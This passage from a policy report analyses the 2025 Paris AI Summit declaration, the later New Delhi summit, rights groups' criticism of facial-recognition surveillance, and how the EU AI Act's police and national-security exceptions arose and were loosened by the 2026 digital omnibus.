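This defence works for the declaration as a whole, but less well for its wording on human rights. Eleven months earlier, all 193 UN members had supported the stronger wording in the UN resolution, including China, which co-sponsored it and later signed the Paris declaration. The change of government in Washington might have made that agreement harder to repeat, but the United States refused to sign in Paris anyway.

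The American government did not give an exact reason for not signing. In his speech at the summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said AI must remain free from "ideological bias". Transformer had already doubted that the Trump administration would sign, because the draft emphasized diversity, inclusivity and sustainability.

The reasons Britain gave were not very clear. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the government would only join initiatives in the national interest. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that the government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", and that a minister, Alex Norris, denied it was siding with the United States. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data could not tell whether Britain objected to any particular part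 of the text.

Neither government publicly named the human-rights passages as the obstacle. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign, blamed the refusals on the text's weakness. Both countries refused to sign despite the weak wording, though they had signed the Council of Europe's much more demanding convention five months before.

### Did any rights groups endorse it?

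The Élysée's English release has 73 entries under "Signatories". They include the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, and BEUC, which represents European consumers, though one might expect to find both among the critics. The UN, the OECD, Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face are also listed.

This was probably an early version, because it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) corrects both mistakes and has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60, although most press reports give the figure as 61.

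Both shorter lists omit CDT and BEUC, but they also omit every other non-governmental body because their headings refer to signatory countries, so the omission does not show that the two groups withdrew. The only evidence that they endorsed the declaration is one official release with at least two errors, which is too little to count them as supporters. If they did endorse it, the rights groups were less united against the text than the published verdicts suggest.

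### Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital argued that the declaration mattered less than the institutions and money that came out of the summit. Two initiatives are the main test of his argument.

The declaration refers to Current AI as a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Its nine founding countries were Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. They intended it to support shared data, open models, audits, computing power and training. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that Italy voted for the declaration but reserved its decision on joining the platform because there were "not enough details about it".

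The rights groups that welcomed Current AI were more trusting of it than Italy was. Access Now liked that it gave civil society a prominent role as a counterweight to private monopolies, and wanted it to fund digital-rights movements and work on problems that affect marginalised groups. Marcus also saw promise in it, provided it got enough support and stayed independent. Current AI was still only a plan when they praised it, so Italy's caution was reasonable too.

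The Coalition for Sustainable AI started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 countries besides France, according to the launch announcement, *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). France led it with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. Access Now and Müller and Spielkamp had grounds to want binding obligations, since so many members came from the industry whose energy use was the problem. But companies might not have joined a coalition that imposed any, and Marcus thought the coalition at least proposed a future in which people use AI sustainably.

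Bracken's argument is good on public interest AI and perhaps on the environment, but weaker on the complaint about human rights. Current AI could pay for audits that expose a discriminatory welfare algorithm, but it cannot make a ministry switch the algorithm off or compensate the people it harmed.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Amnesty International responded more harshly than it had in Paris. In Amnesty's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, Erika Guevara Rosas says strong engagement with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start" and calls the whole summit series "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections".

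Much of Guevara Rosas's criticism is about the host, India. Amnesty had documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that shut thousands of people out of social protection, including help with food, income and housing. It had also investigated facial recognition in the city of Hyderabad. Guevara Rosas said world leaders praised India's technological progress while such concerns "were papered over".

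Guevara Rosas is judging India's record and AI summits in general, and she does not discuss the wording of the New Delhi declaration. Her criticism is strongest on binding protections, which the Paris declaration did not provide. She asked states for "clear prohibitions around technologies that are incompatible with human rights". The General Assembly had called on states to stop using such systems nearly two years earlier, but it let each government decide which systems those were.

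## Facial recognition, surveillance and the loosening of the EU AI Act

Facial recognition is one of the technologies that rights groups most want governments to ban outright. Amnesty International (2024) asked for a ban on remote biometric technologies that lead to "mass and discriminatory surveillance", covering their sale, use and export by both companies and governments. Amnesty is targeting identification, in which a computer compares a stranger's face with a database to find out who the person is, rather than the use of one's own face to unlock a phone.

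Just before the summit, in Amnesty International's *Global/France* (2025), Damini Satija listed facial recognition for mass surveillance among the uses of AI she called "incompatible with our rights". Access Now took Google's retreat from its voluntary pledge on surveillance and weapons as a sign that governments urgently needed robust rules.

### New York and Hyderabad

Amnesty bases its case partly on its own research. In 2021 thousands of volunteers marked every surveillance camera they could see in street-level photographs of New York road junctions, counting 15,280 in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. Amnesty compared the camera locations with population data and found that areas of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with a higher proportion of non-white residents had more cameras compatible with facial recognition. After the Paris summit, Amnesty's research director wrote in The Wire that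 the police system was also eroding the rights of Black Lives Matter protesters.

In the same year, Amnesty International investigated Hyderabad, India, with the Internet Freedom Foundation and ARTICLE 19. Volunteers mapped the visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, and the researchers estimated how much ground each camera could see. The cameras covered about 54% of one and 63% of the other.

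Both studies measured what the police could do, not what they did. A given camera may never feed a facial recognition search, but people deciding whether to join a protest don't know which cameras do. Rights groups worry partly that this uncertainty will keep people at home.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU AI Act contains a ban on live facial recognition by the police, though a narrower one than Amnesty wants. Article 5, in the text published by the Council of the EU, forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

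- finding missing people, or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The listed crimes, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex II* (2024), include terrorism, murder, kidnapping and drug trafficking. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay, because the system would still count as real-time.

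Other bans in Article 5 still allow some police uses of AI. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border guards may. Article 5 also bans the use of biometric data to deduce a person's race, religion or political opinions, but exempts the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

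The EU AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. A company whose product falls into a listed high-risk area can decide for itself that the product isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must document its reasoning and register the system, but it doesn't need approval. However, a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, so many of the welfare algorithms in the *Le Monde* statement would have trouble using this exemption.

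Article 2(3) exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, regardless of who operates them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*).

### Facial recognition at a demonstration

The AI Act does not allow police to run live facial recognition at a march against a new motorway simply to find out who is there. They may be allowed to use it if they have good reason to think that a murder suspect will be in the crowd, but only if their country has passed a law permitting such use. The Act requires much less of them if the operation is exclusively a matter of national security.

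| Safeguard | Law enforcement | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One of those permitted by Article 5 | Any exclusively national security purpose |
| National law authorising the use | Required | Not required by the Act |
| Approval by a judge or independent authority | Required beforehand; in an emergency, police must ask within 24 hours | Not required by the Act |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Required | Not required by the Act |
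| Registration in an EU database | Required, but may follow in an emergency | Not required by the Act |
| Notice to the data protection authority | Required for each use | Not required by the Act |
| Constitution and European Convention on Human Rights | Apply | Apply |

For law-enforcement use, the judge must also limit the time, the place and the people sought. If the judge refuses an emergency request, police must stop the search and delete everything from it. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based on a match alone.

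These are serious safeguards, but they mostly protect the person the police are looking for. To find one suspect, the cameras have to scan every face on the march. A judge can decide that this is proportionate, and the other marchers have no say. Amnesty wants a complete ban. Defenders of the exceptions would reply that this would also stop police from using facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child.

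In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches. Attending a banned assembly was a minor offence punishable by a fine. Live identification for that purpose would fail the EU AI Act's test, because the offence is neither on the Act's list nor punishable by four years in prison.

The national security exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for that purpose, which should prevent the worst abuse. If officers also use the facial recognition matches to prosecute marchers for vandalism, they are enforcing ordinary law and the Act applies again. But outsiders would struggle to find out, because nobody has to register the system or notify an authority. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, in theory and in practice.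 It also argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future judgment could narrow it.

Police can more easily film a march and search the footage afterwards. The AI Act treats such searches as high-risk but doesn't ban them. Amnesty's evidence from New York is largely about this kind of search. In 2020, for example, the police there used facial recognition in their pursuit of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser, which a ban on live identification would not have prevented.

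### How governments obtained the exceptions

Three weeks before the summit, Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, published *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which traced the origins of many of these exceptions. The reporters had obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the 27 EU ambassadors and spoken to people who took part in the negotiations.

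According to the minutes of a meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. That November, as the talks neared their end, governments sought exceptions. France wrote that police must be able to search for a person who displays a religious belief or political opinion, for instance with a badge, if that person is involved in violent extremism or presents a terrorist risk. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes that would justify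 live facial recognition. Greece asked for prisons and border zones to be excluded from any ban.

They didn't get everything they wanted. A participant told the journalists that Parliament's negotiators had secured a requirement for authorisation by an independent national authority, but only after a night of negotiation in which the bans came up at six in the morning.

The documents are the best evidence in the whole dispute over surveillance, because they connect named governments to particular exceptions. The article is less reliable when it explains the law:

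- Maggiore and colleagues write that governments would gain the power to track citizens in public "in a matter of days". The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and before that date the Act had restricted nothing. Governments lost some freedom that day, though less than the Parliament had wanted.
- They write that police could freely target protests with AI surveillance if they had national security concerns. The Act asks for an exclusive national security purpose, and a concern isn't enough.
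- They write that shops may no longer use emotion recognition to work out what customers intend to buy. The ban covers only workplaces and education.
- They are right that the national security exemption extends to private contractors. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* confirms that it applies to public and private bodies alike.
- They are also right that companies may classify their own products. An internal document from the Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity" this allows.

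Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, is very critical of governments' use of algorithms but expects the exemptions to have little practical effect. He said it is "not correct" to conclude that something is allowed because the Act makes an exception for it, since national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. His argument is legally persuasive, because the Act itself gives police no power to use live facial recognition, and a country that wants it must pass its own law to allow it.

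Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured. She pointed out that oversight usually starts after the violation, and that the people affected often can't complain or don't expect anyone to listen. Ekker describes how a court would probably rule, but van Brakel doubts that many cases will get that far. Her point matters more for marchers who never learn that a camera identified them, because they won't know they have anything to challenge.

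### The cameras at the Paris Olympics

Maggiore and colleagues also linked France's position in Brussels to the AI-powered video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics, which Amnesty had called a serious threat to civic freedoms. The French law that authorised the experiment expressly forbade facial recognition. The software detected events such as an abandoned bag, a dense crowd or a person moving against the flow, but it did not identify anyone, so the AI Act's ban on live identification does not cover it.

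Critics can still object that the cameras accustom people to automated monitoring, and that adding identification later would be technically easy, although it would require a new law. The original authorisation for automated monitoring expired on 31 March 2025. In April the Constitutional Council struck down an extension to 2027 because parliament had attached it to an unrelated transport bill. The government then proposed another extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

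### What changed after the summit

Negotiators settled the AI Act's exceptions for police and national security in December 2023, fourteen months before the Paris summit, so the summit could not have caused them. The loosening that began around the summit mostly concerned rules for companies.

In Paris, Macron said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" and promised simpler rules. Von der Leyen defended the AI Act as one set of rules for the whole EU, but added, "we have to cut red tape". JD Vance said he was pleased to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conversations there.

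On the summit's second day, the European Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal had been stuck for more than two years, so Vance's speech is unlikely to explain the decision, but the withdrawal was still a loss for rights groups. The EU's revised law on defective products covers software, but only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate someone for discrimination by a welfare algorithm.

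The bigger change was the digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026) described the deal as weakening and delaying industry's duties. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

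The final text is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). From the rights groups' point of view, it made these changes for the worse:

- The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in policing, migration and welfare, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI inside regulated products start a year late, on 2 August 2028.
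- Companies that decide their product isn't high-risk no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons.
- Employers must "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI, where before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Most AI in machinery moves out of the Act's direct reach and into separate machinery rules.

The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for the companies that exempt themselves, but the legislators kept it, calling it "crucial" for public accountability. They also added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They left the ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions unchanged.

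The delay will last longer than the new dates suggest. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it doesn't have to comply until it significantly changes the design. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 at the latest. A welfare office that buys a risk-scoring tool in the autumn of 2027 could run it for almost three years before the high-risk rules apply. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from the start.

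The delay also postpones the Act's requirement that police get approval to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, and its article on how to assess effects on fundamental rights. Police must still make such an assessment before using live facial recognition, but until December 2027 it is unclear how thorough it has to be.

The rest of the omnibus, which covers data protection, is unfinished. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that member states agreed on their position only on 21 October 2026, and that it would make more personal data available for training AI.

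### Do the rules cost Europe innovation?

Governments give two reasons for loosening the rules. The much better one is that companies could not have complied in time. In the preamble to the new regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. Companies can hardly prove that they meet standards that do not exist yet. This justifies a delay, although the burden falls on the people the rules were meant to protect, who did not cause it.

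The more ambitious argument against strict rules is that they drive business away. In November 2023, the French delegation warned that companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role". A technology industry association also complained that the 2023 deal had abandoned a sensible focus on risk. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still thinks that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She regards the omnibus as largely cosmetic because it postponed those demands without solving the problem.

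There is little evidence for this. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the whole omnibus as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029, but that figure is a forecast of compliance costs and does not measure inventions that Europe would otherwise miss. The high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody has been able to observe their effect on innovation. Macron announced €109 billion of investment when the AI Act was already law. This is weak evidence against an exodus, because most of the Act's duties have little to do with where a company builds a data centre.

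Satija called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false" dichotomy that technology companies repeat to stifle rules based on human rights. Documentation and testing do take time, which burdens small firms most, so her claim is wrong if it means that regulation has no downsides. It is more convincing as a claim that governments can protect rights and still have a successful industry. The omnibus is a small example, since it reduced companies' paperwork and also banned a category of product.

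The argument about innovation is also largely irrelevant to police surveillance. If live facial recognition in public were banned, some suppliers would lose contracts, but hospitals and start-ups could still use AI. Governments mostly cited security to defend those exceptions, so rights groups have to answer the security argument.

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies found the changes too slow, while digital-rights groups thought they went too far.

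The European Commission has meanwhile declined to extend the bans. In its 2025 public consultation, several respondents asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration, where officials might use it on asylum seekers. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that there is no immediate need, because no empirical evidence shows that the high-risk rules are insufficient. But those rules had not started to apply, so such evidence could not yet exist. Evidence about the existing bans is also scarce. A year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action.
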